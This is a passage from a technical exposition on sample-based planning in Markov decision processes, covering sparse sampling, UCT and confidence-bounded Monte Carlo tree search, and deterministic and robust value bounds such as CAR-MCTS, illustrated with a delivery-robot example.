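For the same example, the formula gives C ≈ 545,000, so choosing one action takes (2 × 545,000)⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10³⁶ simulator calls, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ years at a billion calls per second. Sampling the whole MDP at 64 calls per state would take fewer calls for any problem with under about 10³⁴ states.

Estimating a fixed policy's value from one start state to within the same error of 0.5, with 95% confidence, takes 131 rollouts of six steps each, or 786 simulator calls. Stopping after six steps omits at most 0.03 of the return, which leaves a margin of 0.47 for sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of rollouts from this margin and the range of the six-step return, which lies between −1.97 and 1.97. The guarantee is narrower because it covers only one policy and one start state, but this explains little of the difference.

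Most of it comes from the maximum. For a fixed policy, the return of a single rollout is an unbiased estimate of the value. Each step can follow one random next state, because errors in either direction cancel when the tester averages over rollouts. The errors do not cancel when the planner takes a maximum, so the delivery robot's planner produced estimates that were too high on average. Averaging many of these estimates would not remove the bias. To reduce it, the planner has to average more of the lift's returns before comparing the routes.

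In a tree, this applies at every level. Before the algorithm can take the maximum over the actions, it needs C accurate values below each action, and each of those values requires C accurate values for each action one level further down. The number of samples therefore multiplies with each level, whereas a longer rollout of a fixed policy only adds steps.

Nguyen, Silander and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping Simulation-Based Algorithms with a Suboptimal Policy*, compare two kinds of error in estimating the optimal value. Rollouts of an existing policy reduce sampling error with little computation, but the policy's shortfall from the optimum remains no matter how many rollouts are added. The total error of sparse sampling goes to zero as the tree becomes deeper and wider. Their method adds the existing policy to the tree as an extra option at each node, with a value estimated from rollouts,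 so a shallower tree is enough when the policy is good.

### Why the exponential cost is unavoidable

A better algorithm can't remove the exponential dependence on the horizon in general. Kearns and colleagues prove this with an MDP shaped like a binary tree, in which two actions lead deterministically to different branches. One leaf, chosen at random, has a reward, and all other rewards are zero. Simulator calls reveal nothing about the reward's location until the planner tries the right leaf, so the number of calls has to grow like 2ᴴ.

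How deep the reward can be hidden depends on the discount factor. Suppose the leaf gives a reward of 1 at every step after the agent reaches it, as in the version of the proof in *Online Planning*. With γ = 0.95, a leaf 58 steps away has a discounted value of just over 1 from the start, twice the tolerance of 0.5. There are 2⁵⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, leaves at that depth, and a planner that has tried only a small share of them will usually miss the reward.

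With γ = 0.5, however, a reward that matters at this tolerance can be at most two steps away, so the lower-bound argument shows only that a few calls are necessary and does not explain the 10³⁶ in the worked example. For a fixed γ, the lower bound grows as a power of 1/ε, whereas the number of calls sparse sampling makes grows like (1/ε) raised to a multiple of log(1/ε). Kearns and colleagues left closing this gap as an open problem.

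### Cheaper versions and their conditions

Several changes reduce the computation while keeping a guarantee, and Kearns and colleagues proposed most of them in the original paper. The table shows them applied to the worked example.

| Version | Simulator calls for one action | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| As in the theorem | 1.7 × 10³⁶ | None |
| Fewer samples at deeper levels | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | A slightly larger error |
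| Leaf values from a value estimate | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | The estimate is within 0.1 of V* at every state |
| Merging identical states at the same depth | At most 5.5 × 10⁹ | At most 1,000 reachable states |
| One sample per action | 126 | No randomness in the transitions |

The second row uses γ²ⁱC samples at depth i, since discounting makes errors far from the root less important. In the third row, a good value estimate at the leaves cuts the required depth from six to two. A learned value function could provide that estimate, but the guarantee holds only if its error is bounded at every state, and training rarely gives such a bound.

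Other algorithms decide during the search where to sample. Walsh, Goschin and Littman (2010), in *Integrating Sample-Based Planning and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced forward search sparse sampling, which keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of every node. Each simulated run follows the action with the highest upper bound and then moves to the next state that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty. The search stops when the lower bound of one action at the root exceeds the upper bounds of all the others, and it returns the action that full sparse sampling would have chosen from the same samples. These bounds enclose the value computed from the full sampled tree, which still has sampling error. Nguyen and colleagues show that in the worst case the search prunes nothing and may take up to H times as long as sparse sampling. If the user stops it early, it may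 return a different action from the one full sparse sampling would choose.

The number of calls that adaptive sampling saves depends on the problem. *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2020) tests a method that stops sooner when one action is clearly better than the rest. On a problem with 200 states, five actions, two possible next states per action and γ = 0.7, sparse sampling needs at least 8 × 10⁹ calls for a tolerance of 1, according to the paper, and the adaptive method needed about a tenth as many. Grill, Valko and Munos (2026), in *Blazing the trails before beating the path*, first presented in 2016, limit the search to states that near-optimal policies can reach, so the number of calls depends on how many such states there are.

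### What the theorem is good for

In practice, people run sparse sampling with smaller settings than the theorem requires, so its guarantee does not apply. Asmuth and Littman (2012), in *Learning is planning*, call the worst-case width "ludicrous" and tune both the width and the number of simulated runs. They argue that small values often work because many problems are nearly deterministic, so a few samples per action reveal the usual outcome. Nguyen and colleagues likewise choose a width that roughly matches how random the problem is.

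The theorem shows that near-optimal planning is possible with an amount of computation that does not depend on the number of states. Walsh and colleagues use this result in systems that learn the rules of a very large but compactly described world. Earlier systems could learn such rules from a manageable amount of data, but then needed a planner whose running time grew with the number of states. Using a sample-based planner instead removed this dependence and preserved the guarantee on the amount of data.

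The theorem also differs from a bound computed from test rollouts because it holds before anyone runs the planner, at every state and for every MDP with bounded rewards, provided that the simulator is right. But it guarantees only that the planner's value is close to the optimal value, which is usually unknown and may itself be too low. The planner's estimate at the root supplies the missing information about the optimal value. In the worked example, this estimate is within 1/16 of the optimal value with a probability of at least 31/32, and the planner's value is within 0.5 of the optimal value. Subtracting 1/16 and then 0.5 from the estimate therefore gives a lower bound, with the same probability, on what the planner earns from that state.

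If a planner's settings keep computation manageable, the tester can certify it more simply. The planner is itself a policy, so the tester can fix its settings, run it from start to finish 131 times and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the returns. With six decisions per run, this takes 786 calls to the planner. The bound covers only the tested start, but it requires no assumption about the quality of the search.

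### When the agent cannot see the state

So far the agent has always observed the full state. In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), it receives only observations that depend on the state, so it has to keep a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states it might be in.

Suppose the robot can't see whether the lift is waiting but can hear its motor, whose loudness varies continuously. A direct extension of sparse sampling would simulate many possible worlds and create a branch for each loudness reading. No two simulated readings are exactly equal, so each branch would contain only one world. The planner would then pick the best route for that world, as if the reading had revealed whether the lift was waiting, and would overestimate the robot's expected reward.

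Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg (2019), in *Sparse Tree Search Optimality Guarantees in POMDPs with Continuous Observation Spaces*, solve this by keeping all the simulated worlds, called particles, in every branch and weighting each one by how likely it was to produce the observation. They prove that the resulting action values are accurate with high probability. The algorithm needs a formula for the probability density of each observation, which a pure simulator does not supply. It also expands every node, so its running time still grows exponentially with the horizon. The proof supports the weighting used in faster planners, but not their rules for deciding where to search.

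A later theorem by Lim and others, quoted in *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026), shows how weighting increases the number of particles needed. Let d be the largest ratio between the density that the planner wants to average over and the density that it samples from. Estimating a quantity between −1 and 1 to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 900 particles if d = 1 and about 91,000 if d = 10, because the number grows with the square of d.

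Lev-Yehudi and Indelman use the same kind of weighting to avoid the exponential growth in computation in fully observed problems. Their planner draws one shared set of next states for each time step, rather than a separate set for every state and action. It evaluates every action on this shared set, weighting each next state by how likely that action was to lead there. The graph then grows by one layer per step instead of branching. For a finite set of actions and a horizon of T steps, the number of sampled states is of order d²T⁵/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors and the scale of the rewards.

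This is compatible with the lower bound because the method additionally requires the transition densities, or a smoothed approximation of them, and a d that does not grow exponentially with the horizon. The binary tree with one hidden reward violates the second condition. At depth t it has 2ᵗ states, each reachable by only one sequence of actions, so any shared distribution gives some state a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ, and d is at least 2ᵗ.

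In one control problem, the planner looked 50 steps ahead with 512 states per layer and 64 candidate actions per state, and took up to 0.7 seconds per decision on a graphics processor. It matched or outperformed tree-based planners that were allowed up to a second per decision. However, the theorem does not apply to these runs, because the planner used heuristics that the proof does not cover, such as fitting the shared distribution to the transitions just sampled.

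## Confidence bounds inside Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling tries every action equally often at every node, including actions that already look poor. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) runs one simulation at a time and uses the results so far to decide where to send the next one. Its best-known version, UCT, decides by computing an upper confidence bound for each action. This is not a sound bound on the action's value, although the formula resembles Hoeffding's inequality.

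### How UCT chooses where to search

In 2006, Coulom's Go program Crazy Stone combined a growing search tree with averages over random continuations. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT the same year. Each simulation has four stages.

1. Starting at the root, move repeatedly to the child with the highest upper confidence bound, until some action at the current node is still untried.
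2. Try that action and add a node for the result.
3. Score the new node. The usual method is a *playout*, which continues to the end with a simple, often random, policy. A learned value function can replace it.
4. Include the score in the average of every node on the path.

For returns between 0 and 1, Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, give the bound for node i as

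Bᵢ = X̄ᵢ + √( 2 ln p / nᵢ )

Here X̄ᵢ is the average return of the simulations that passed through the node, nᵢ is the number of those simulations, and p is the number of visits to the node's parent. The second term, the *bonus*, shrinks each time the search visits the node and grows slowly when the search visits the node's siblings instead.

Suppose 70 of the robot's first 100 simulations took the corridor, with an average return of 0.92, and 30 took the lift, with an average of 0.90. The bonuses are 0.36 and 0.55, so the upper bounds are 1.28 for the corridor and 1.45 for the lift, and UCT tries the lift next. No return can exceed 1, so neither bound adds information about an action's value, but UCT can still use them to rank the actions.

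### Why the bounds are not certificates

Kocsis and Szepesvári took the formula from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines that each pay out from a fixed, unknown distribution. In that problem, the bonus is Hoeffding's margin with δ = p⁻⁴. The leaves of a search tree behave like these machines, since every visit to a leaf draws a new return from the same distribution.

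Hoeffding's margin fails higher in the tree. The average at a node includes returns from inferior actions, such as the robot's lift rides, and their share changes as the search selects the better action more often, so the returns do not come from one distribution. They are not independent either, because each result influences which action the search tries next. The average can differ from the node's value because of chance and because of poor choices further down the tree, and Hoeffding's margin covers only chance.

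UCT eventually recovers from poor early results because ln p grows without limit, so the search returns to every action infinitely often. Coquelin and Munos show how long this can take, using a deterministic tree of D successive choices. For D = 10, the second action at the root leads to a branch where every leaf gives a reward of 0.9. The first action leads to another choice, where the second action gives 0.8, and so on down to 0. Only the path that takes the first action all ten times gives 1. Until the last step, each move along the best path leads to worse alternatives than the one before.

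As long as the search has not found the final reward, the first action at the root averages at most 0.8. UCT picks it only when its bonus makes up the difference of at least 0.1, which requires

p ≥ exp( n / 200 )

where n is the number of visits the first action has had. Reaching 2,000 visits takes at least 22,000 simulations, and reaching 10,000 takes at least 5 × 10²¹. The next node down has the same difficulty, with only the visits that get through to it. Coquelin and Munos conclude that the number of simulations before the search first finds the reward of 1 can be of the order of exp(exp(…exp(1)…)), with D − 1 exponentials. The *regret*, meaning the total reward lost compared with following the best path in every simulation, can grow just as fast.

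The bounds are false during this period. With D = 10, after 10,000 simulations, UCT's upper bound for the first action is about 0.94, although the action is worth 1. Anyone who trusted the bound would conclude that no policy could earn 0.95.

Coquelin and Munos also describe versions with true upper bounds. One multiplies the bonus by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of levels below the node, enough to account for the search's poor choices there. Near the root, the bonus is then so much larger than the average rewards that the search tries both actions almost equally often for a time exponential in D, even if one branch contains only rewards of 1 and the other only rewards of 0. Another version computes bounds only at the leaves and gives each node the highest bound among its children. Its regret stays below a limit that doesn't depend on how long the search runs but grows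 like 2ᴰ.

### What the corrected analysis guarantees

The dependence between returns also left a gap in the original proof that UCT converges. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, trace the gap to a lemma that requires a form of independence the search lacks. The proof needed large deviations in a node's regret to be exponentially rare, but earlier work had shown that even in an ordinary bandit, the probability of a deviation of size z can fall only polynomially in z.

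Shah and colleagues therefore build their analysis on the weaker property. They prove that if the averages at a node's children converge, and the probability of a deviation of size z there falls like 1/z^ξ, then the node's own average has both properties, with a smaller exponent. In their main setting, the exponent drops from ξ to ξ/4 − 1 at each level. Returns at the leaves are independent and bounded, so ξ can start as high as the depth of the tree requires, and the proof then applies the result level by level from the leaves to the root.

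It works only with a larger bonus. Up to a constant, the new bonus is

p^(1/4) / √nᵢ

With the constant set to 1, a node with 100 visits whose parent has 10,000 gets a bonus of 1.0, compared with 0.43 under UCT. If the parent reaches a million visits while the node stays at 100, the bonuses rise to 3.2 and 0.53, so the search returns to neglected actions much sooner than under UCT. Shah and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, already used a bonus of √p/nᵢ, which also grows as a power of the parent's visit count p.

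With this bonus and a tree of depth H, the estimate V̂ₙ at the root after n simulations satisfies

| E[V̂ₙ] − V* | ≤ γᴴ ε₀ + O( 1/√n )

where ε₀ is the largest error in the values assigned to the leaves. With γ = 0.95, a depth of 10 and leaf values accurate to 0.1, the first term is 0.06, and no number of simulations removes it.

This theorem guarantees convergence, but it doesn't certify the result of a single search, because it concerns the expected estimate, averaged over many searches. The constant hidden in O(1/√n) also depends on the gaps between the actions' values, which are unknown before the search, and it can be enormous. Coquelin and Munos had analyzed a bonus of exactly this form in 2007 and concluded that its regret can still grow like exp(exp(D)) in the depth D. Their result is consistent with the theorem, which fixes the depth and lets the constant depend on it.

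The theorem also assumes deterministic transitions, with randomness only in the rewards. Cömer and colleagues extended the analysis to random transitions in 2025, according to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026). Santos and colleagues prove a similar result for a search that penalizes variability in cost as well as high cost. The search's error also shrinks like 1/√n, but with a factor that grows exponentially with risk aversion.

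### Searches that stop at a stated confidence

A search can give a confidence level if it computes intervals from samples only at the leaves, where the samples are independent, and derives all other intervals from the leaf intervals. Kaufmann and Koolen (2017), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Best Arm Identification*, do this for two-player games with a tree fixed in advance. A node's value is the highest of its children's values if the player moves there (a MAX node) and the lowest if the opponent does (a MIN node). Each leaf has an unknown probability of winning, which the search can sample by running a playout.

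Every leaf gets a confidence sequence, with the total error probability δ divided among the leaves. At a MAX node, the lower bound is the highest of the children's lower bounds, and the upper bound is the highest of their upper bounds. A MIN node uses the lowest of each instead. If every leaf interval contains its leaf's true value, then every interval higher in the tree also contains its node's true value, no matter how the search chose its samples.

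For example, suppose the replies to one move have intervals of [0.50, 0.60] and [0.55, 0.90], and the replies to another have [0.30, 0.45] and [0.60, 0.80]. The first move's interval is then [0.50, 0.60] and the second's is [0.30, 0.45]. These intervals don't overlap, so the search can stop and recommend the first move, even though the value of one leaf is still very uncertain.

To finish quickly, the method compares its current best guess with a challenger, the other move with the highest upper bound. It selects whichever has the wider confidence interval and follows the most promising replies down to a leaf. It stops when the challenger's upper bound exceeds the best guess's lower bound by less than ε. The recommended move then has a value within ε of the best move's with probability at least 1 − δ.

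On 10,000 random trees with 1,000 leaves each, Kaufmann and Koolen's method took about 142,000 playouts on average for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1. An older method that samples all surviving leaves equally took 2.25 million. Kaufmann and Koolen saw no errors, although δ allowed an error rate of up to 10%, so their method still draws more samples than it needs. They left UCT out of the comparison because it has no natural stopping rule.

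In an MDP, the state that follows an action is random. The algorithm in *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* therefore keeps, for each action, a set of transition probabilities that are plausible given the simulated transitions. The upper bound on an action's value uses the most favorable probabilities in the set and the upper bounds of the next states. The lower bound uses the least favorable probabilities and the lower bounds. If the plausible probabilities that the lift is waiting range from 45% to 55%, the value of taking the lift lies between 0.894 and 0.906. The corridor is worth 0.92, which is above the lift's upper bound, so the planner can stop.

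The stopping rule and the form of the guarantee are the same as in the game method. In the worst case, the number of simulator calls still grows exponentially with the horizon H, but it is lower than the paper's figure for sparse sampling by a factor of about H³. Large differences between actions reduce the bound on the number of calls further. If the best action leads all the others by ten times the tolerance, the bound falls by a factor of 100.

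The guarantee covers one decision. When the agent plans again at every step, the losses add up, as with sparse sampling, but here the chances of error add up too. Without discounting, the total shortfall over H steps is at most Hε with probability at least 1 − Hδ.

### Deciding whether the value reaches a threshold

A certifier often needs to know only whether the value is high enough, not which action is best. *An Efficient Algorithm for Thresholding Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Nameki, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) presents a search algorithm for this problem. Given a fixed tree of MAX and MIN nodes and a threshold θ, the algorithm decides whether the root's value is at least θ ("win") or below it ("lose"), and is wrong with probability at most δ.

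In an example game, the player has two moves and the opponent has three replies to each. The player's winning probabilities after the three replies are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80 for the first move, and 0.40, 0.60 and 0.60 for the second. The opponent picks the reply that is worst for the player, so the moves are worth 0.55 and 0.40, and the root is worth 0.55. With θ = 0.5, the correct answer is "win".

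*Stopping statistic.* The search measures how strongly the samples speak against the opposite answer. For a leaf with N samples and an observed winning rate x of at least θ, the evidence is N × d(x, θ), where

d(x, θ) = x ln(x/θ) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − θ))

The evidence at a leaf is the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihood of the samples under the observed rate and their likelihood under θ. When the current answer is "win", a leaf with an observed rate below θ contributes 0. The evidence at a MIN node is the smallest among its children, because a single bad reply would overturn the answer. The evidence at a MAX node is the sum over its children, because every good move would have to turn out bad. When the current answer is "lose", only leaves with observed rates below θ contribute evidence, and the rules for MAX and MIN nodes are swapped. The search stops when the evidence at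 the root reaches a threshold that depends on δ.

*Sampling rule.* Keeping the evidence equal across a MIN node's children raises their minimum fastest. A leaf close to the threshold yields little evidence per sample, so it needs most of the samples. The table shows this for the first move, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and evidence of ln(1/δ) = 23.0 at each leaf.

| Winning probability after the reply | Evidence per sample | Share of samples | Samples |
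|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.0050 | 92.0% | 4,597 |
| 0.70 | 0.0823 | 5.6% | 280 |
| 0.80 | 0.1927 | 2.4% | 119 |

The second move's leaves get no share of the samples, because the answer requires proving only that one move is good enough. These shares and the total match a six-leaf example by Nameki and colleagues, who give 4,996.8 samples as the lower bound. For very small δ, no method with the same guarantee can use substantially fewer samples on average.

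The winning probabilities are unknown, so the search calculates each leaf's share of the samples from its current estimates. It then samples the leaf whose share is largest relative to the number of samples that leaf already has. If a leaf has far fewer samples than the rest, the search samples it first, so that unlucky early results don't skew the search permanently.

An older rule samples the leaf that is furthest below its target share of all samples so far. Nameki and colleagues describe a search that has used 10,000 samples, almost all on the wrong move, before its estimates become accurate. The older rule then sets a target of at least 9,200 samples for the first leaf, although 4,597 are enough. The new rule leaves the wasted samples out of its calculation and finishes after roughly 5,000 more.

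These totals omit some of the samples the search needs. The proof requires a limit well above ln(1/δ), because the guarantee must hold for all leaves together and at every possible stopping time. In the six-leaf example, the formula gives a limit of about 117 instead of 23, so the search would need about 26,000 samples, five times the lower bound. At an ordinary 95% confidence level it would still need about 18,000, because most of the limit then does not depend on δ. At δ = 10⁻⁶⁰ it would need just under twice the lower bound.

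Nameki and colleagues tested the method on random trees with 9 to 243 leaves, with δ between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶⁰ and 1,000 runs per setting. They report average sample counts as multiples of the lower bound. The new rule approached the bound much faster than the older ones as δ shrank, while Kaufmann and Koolen's method did not seem to approach it. No run gave a wrong answer, but this is weak evidence for such small error rates, because 1,000 runs without an error show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below 0.3%.

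The comparison with Kaufmann and Koolen's method is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Nameki and colleagues replaced the limit in that method's leaf intervals with their own, larger one. With the original intervals, a search could return "win" as soon as the root's lower bound reached 0.5. In the six-leaf example at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this takes about 8,300 samples of the first move's leaves if the observed rates match the true ones.

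With a small change to the stopping statistic, the search returns a move worth at least θ or reports that none exists. An agent that has to act on the answer needs this version, since "win" means only that a good move exists. *ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) studies the reverse problem, in which the number of samples is fixed in advance.

### What the answer covers

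A confidence bound on the root's value applies to the tree as built, with leaves scored by playouts, and that value can be above or below the true value of the game. In the example, a root value of at least 0.5 means that the player wins at least half the time if the opponent picks the reply that is worst for the player and both sides then continue as they do in the playouts. If the playouts are random, a position that a competent opponent would always win may still score 0.8, and more samples would only narrow the confidence interval around 0.8.

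If there is no opponent, transitions are deterministic and the playouts follow a fixed policy to the end of the task, the root's value is what the agent earns by taking the best path through the tree and following the playout policy from there. The agent can achieve this value, so it is never more than the optimal value, and any lower bound on it is also a lower bound on the optimal value. An upper bound on the root's value may be below the optimal value, because a policy better than the one in the playouts might earn more.

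If a learned value function scores the leaves instead, even the lower bound requires a known limit on the function's error, as in sparse sampling.

The confidence level also depends on the tree being fixed before sampling begins. Nameki and colleagues put the full tree for Go at around 10¹⁷² nodes, so practical programs decide during the search which parts to build. Each time a program enlarges its tree and checks again, it is running a new test, so it has to divide δ among the trees.

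## Certain bounds from a partly explored search tree

A planner with an explicit model can look up the probability of every transition it simulates instead of estimating it. Sampling then only determines which branches of the tree to explore, and the planner can use the known probabilities to calculate the total probability of the unexplored branches. If the model is correct, the resulting bounds on expected reward hold with certainty, rather than with probability 1 − δ.

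Suppose the robot's planner has a model in which the lift is waiting with probability ½. It simulates one lift ride, which is slow and returns 0.84. This outcome has probability ½, so it contributes 0.42 to the lift policy's value. The other half of the probability is unexplored, but every delivery takes at least one step, so no return can exceed 0.99. The lift policy's value is therefore between 0.42 and 0.42 + ½ × 0.99 = 0.915. One simulated run along the corridor, where nothing depends on chance, gives exactly 0.92, so the planner can rule out the lift after two simulations.

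If the first ride had been fast, the interval would have been [0.48, 0.975]. A second fast ride would not change it, because the planner counts the probability of each outcome only once. The planner that averaged two simulated rides chose the lift whenever both were fast. A planner that uses the interval can detect that it needs more samples, and once it has sampled one ride of each kind, the interval narrows to the lift's exact value, 0.90.

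### The probability that the tree leaves out

The same calculation works for any fixed policy over H steps, with the reward at each step between r_min and r_max.

1. For each path in the tree, multiply the transition probabilities along it.
2. Multiply each path's probability by the reward at its last step, and add up the results for paths of every length. This sum, V̂, is the part of the policy's value that the tree accounts for.
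3. At each step j, add up the probabilities of the paths that reach it. The total, cⱼ, is the probability that the agent is still inside the tree at that step.
4. Add up c₀ to c_(H−1) to get the *covered mass* m. A complete tree would have m = H, so the mass left out is H − m.

Each unit of missing mass earns at least r_min and at most r_max, so

V̂ + r_min (H − m) ≤ V(π) ≤ V̂ + r_max (H − m)

Massas and Indelman (2026), in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, prove a more general form of this bound that applies to any policy, however it was obtained. For a neural network, the tester runs the network at each node to find which action it takes.

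For example, suppose H = 3, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at every node the tree contains next states with a total probability of 90%. The agent's current state is certain, so the covered mass is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The policy's value is then at least V̂ and at most V̂ + 0.29.

The bound loosens quickly as the horizon grows, because a path that leaves the tree early is missing at every later step as well.

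| Steps | Coverage at each node | Covered mass | Mass left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 2.71 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 99% | 9.56 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 99% | 39.5 | 10.5 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 48.8 | 1.2 |

With 99% coverage over 50 steps, about a fifth of the total is missing. Reducing the missing mass back to 0.29 would require about 99.98% coverage.

Tighter limits on future rewards narrow the interval. The delivery robot earns its reward only once, so a path that leaves the tree can add at most 1 in total, not 1 per step. At 99% coverage, a path has a 0.39 probability of leaving the tree by the last of the 50 steps, so the interval is at most 0.39 wide.

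### Choosing which paths to explore

The bound holds for any choice of paths. The planner may sample them from the model, pick the most probable ones, or follow a rule that depends on earlier results. It may also check the interval after every simulation and stop at any point. With confidence intervals, each check would use part of the allowed error probability δ, but here every interval is certain to contain the true value. Adding paths can only increase the covered probability mass, and when the tree is complete, the result is the exact value that exhaustive model checking would compute.

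The drawback is the number of paths the tree may need. If a single next state has 99% of the probability at each node, one path is enough for the third row of the table. If it takes two next states to reach 99% at each node, the tree needs 2⁴⁹ (about 6 × 10¹⁴) full-length paths. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval of the same width from 168 rollouts, however many next states there are.

Barenboim and Indelman point out in *Online POMDP planning with anytime deterministic optimality guarantees* (2026) that the width of the interval depends on the probability of the omitted states, not their number. A huge problem in which a few outcomes are very likely can have a narrower interval than a small one in which all outcomes are about equally likely. They recommend covering as much probability as possible first, then tightening the limits on the possible reward from the missing paths.

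### From one policy to the best policy

To bound the optimal value, the planner works backwards from the leaves and combines the actions' bounds as at a MAX node in the game search. The upper bound for an action is

reward + Σ p(s′) × upper bound of s′ + missing probability × r_max × steps left

where the sum runs over the next states in the tree. The lower bound uses the lower bounds of the next states and r_min. Every node has to list all the available actions, including untried ones, since the best action might be one of those.

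The lower bound at the root also certifies the policy of always taking the action with the highest lower bound. An agent that follows this policy within the tree earns at least the root's lower bound on average, no matter what it does after leaving the tree.

Barenboim and Indelman first derived bounds of this kind for partially observed problems in *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Guarantees* (2023). In that paper, a path includes the hidden states and the observations, and its probability is the product of the starting, transition and observation probabilities. The bound on the optimal value requires the planner to compute the full belief at every node, which takes a lot of computation when there are many states. The 2026 paper removes this requirement, so the planner can sample states as well as observations. But the bounds then hold only at the root, because the exact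 belief at a deeper node depends on states that the planner has not sampled.

Barenboim and Indelman added the bounds to POMCP, the version of UCT for partially observed problems. One variant searches as POMCP does but takes the action with the highest lower bound. Another also uses the upper bounds to guide the search. The table shows the average total reward at a horizon of 15.

| Test problem | POMCP | Bounds choose the action | Bounds also guide the search |
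|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | −5.59 | −1.05 | 1.53 |
| Rock Sample | 5.69 | 7.86 | 8.50 |
| Baby | −12.49 | −12.13 | −11.97 |
| Navigate to Goal | 68.45 | 62.37 | 61.21 |

The bounds made the planner worse on the last problem. Barenboim and Indelman attribute this to caution, since the search must account for the best and worst cases on every missing path, which may not help when planning time is short. The bounds also did not help on Laser Tag, a much larger problem that they tested at a horizon of 5. When the intervals of several actions still overlap, the action with the highest lower bound may not be the best.

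They also measured how long each variant took to prove that an action was optimal, with a limit of one hour. UCT's exploration bonus faded so fast that the search rarely opened the new branches needed for a proof. When the bounds guided the search, the time grew only linearly with problem size.

### CAR-MCTS: allowing for a set of models

These bounds are certain only if the probabilities in the model are exact. Massas and Indelman relax this condition by allowing a set of models around a nominal one. They bound the *robust value*, the lowest value under any model in the set. In their experiments, a radius ρ limits how much probability can move between next states.

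Uncertainty about the model reduces the covered mass, because the worst-case model may move probability out of the tree. With ρ = 0.1, coverage per step can fall from 90% to 80%. Over three steps, the covered mass is then 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44, and the mass left out rises from 0.29 to 0.56.

For a fixed policy, the bound holds for any set of models. To bound the best robust value, Massas and Indelman assume that the worst probabilities at one node do not depend on those at another. This assumption makes the robust value more pessimistic but lets the planner work backwards one node at a time.

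Their planner, CAR-MCTS (Certified Anytime Robust MCTS), repeats four operations.

1. Starting at the root, take the action with the highest upper bound at each node and sample the next state from the nominal model, until the horizon is reached.
2. Add any new states to the tree.
3. Recompute the bounds along the path, treating all unsampled next states as a single outcome.
4. At each node on the path, prune every action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound.

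The search stops when the lower bound of one root action exceeds the upper bounds of all the others. That action is then certainly optimal for the robust problem over H steps. If the simulation budget runs out first, the planner returns the action with the highest robust value inside the tree and its interval.

### The Frozen Lake experiments

Massas and Indelman tested CAR-MCTS on Frozen Lake, a grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The agent usually moves to the cell it aims for, but sometimes it slips and may land several cells away.

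For a fixed policy on an 8 × 8 grid with a horizon of 6, they grew the tree in 50 different random orders, and the interval always contained the exact value. In a separate test on grids from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16, the planner often certified the best action in about half or more of its decisions with 100 to 200 simulations. With 500 to 1,000 simulations, it did so in nearly all decisions in many settings.

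The largest test used grids from 10 × 10 to 1,000 × 1,000, with a horizon of 5, a budget of 80 and a small chance of slipping from any cell to any other. CAR-MCTS took 5 to 6 milliseconds per decision at every size and used about 0.2 megabytes of memory. Robust Power UCT, a competing method whose calculations involve every state, slowed from 2.1 milliseconds per decision on the smallest grid to 11.6 seconds on the largest.

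These figures show that the computation does not grow with the number of states, but they don't measure the width of the intervals. The slip probability in this test was 0.3. If slips lead to so many different states that the samples include almost none of that 0.3, the tree covers about 70% of the probability at each node, and 2.2 of the 5 units of mass are missing. With the test's radius of 0.1, the missing mass rises to 2.7.

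On a 100 × 100 grid with 20 simulations per decision, CAR-MCTS took at most tens of milliseconds for every horizon from 1 to 10. A robust version of sparse sampling hit a 20-second limit at a horizon of 6, even with only two samples per action.

Massas and Indelman tested the effect of wrong models on a 16 × 16 grid. The agent really slipped 5% of the time, while the planners assumed slip probabilities from 1% to 60%. Each time, ρ was large enough for the set of models to include the true one. With a horizon of 11, CAR-MCTS earned close to the maximum return up to an assumed slip probability of 50%, while ordinary UCT and Robust Power UCT deteriorated sharply. At 60%, CAR-MCTS deteriorated too, because the set of models was so large that planning for the worst one made the agent overly cautious. In another test, with a horizon of 3, all the planners succeeded less often as the real ice became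 more slippery.

The good returns at 50% support CAR-MCTS's search method, but they don't show that its certificates are tight. With a true slip probability of 5%, ρ has to be about 0.44. Even a tree that covers 60% at each node is then guaranteed to cover only 16%, and about 9.8 of the 11 units of mass are missing. An interval that wide rarely shows which of two actions is better, so the planner has to rely on its estimates.

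The horizon H in these experiments is also shorter than the task, and the agent replans after every action. A certified action is optimal for a problem that ends after H steps, but the certificate does not bound the agent's total reward over the whole episode.

### What the planner has to know

The method removes δ but requires the probability of every transition in the tree, or at least a set that contains it. Most simulators are generative models and provide neither. Such a simulator is enough for rollouts and Hoeffding's inequality, but not for computing the covered mass. POMCP needs only a black-box simulator, so adding the certain bounds narrows the range of problems it can handle.

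The policy can be a black box, since the tester needs only its action at each node. A telecom operator could therefore check a vendor's software this way without seeing its code, but would need an explicit model of the network.

The bounds also depend on the states being discrete. If the next state varies continuously, any single next state typically has probability zero, so the covered mass stays at 1, all of it from the current state, however many paths the planner samples.

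## When the same simulations choose and score the policy

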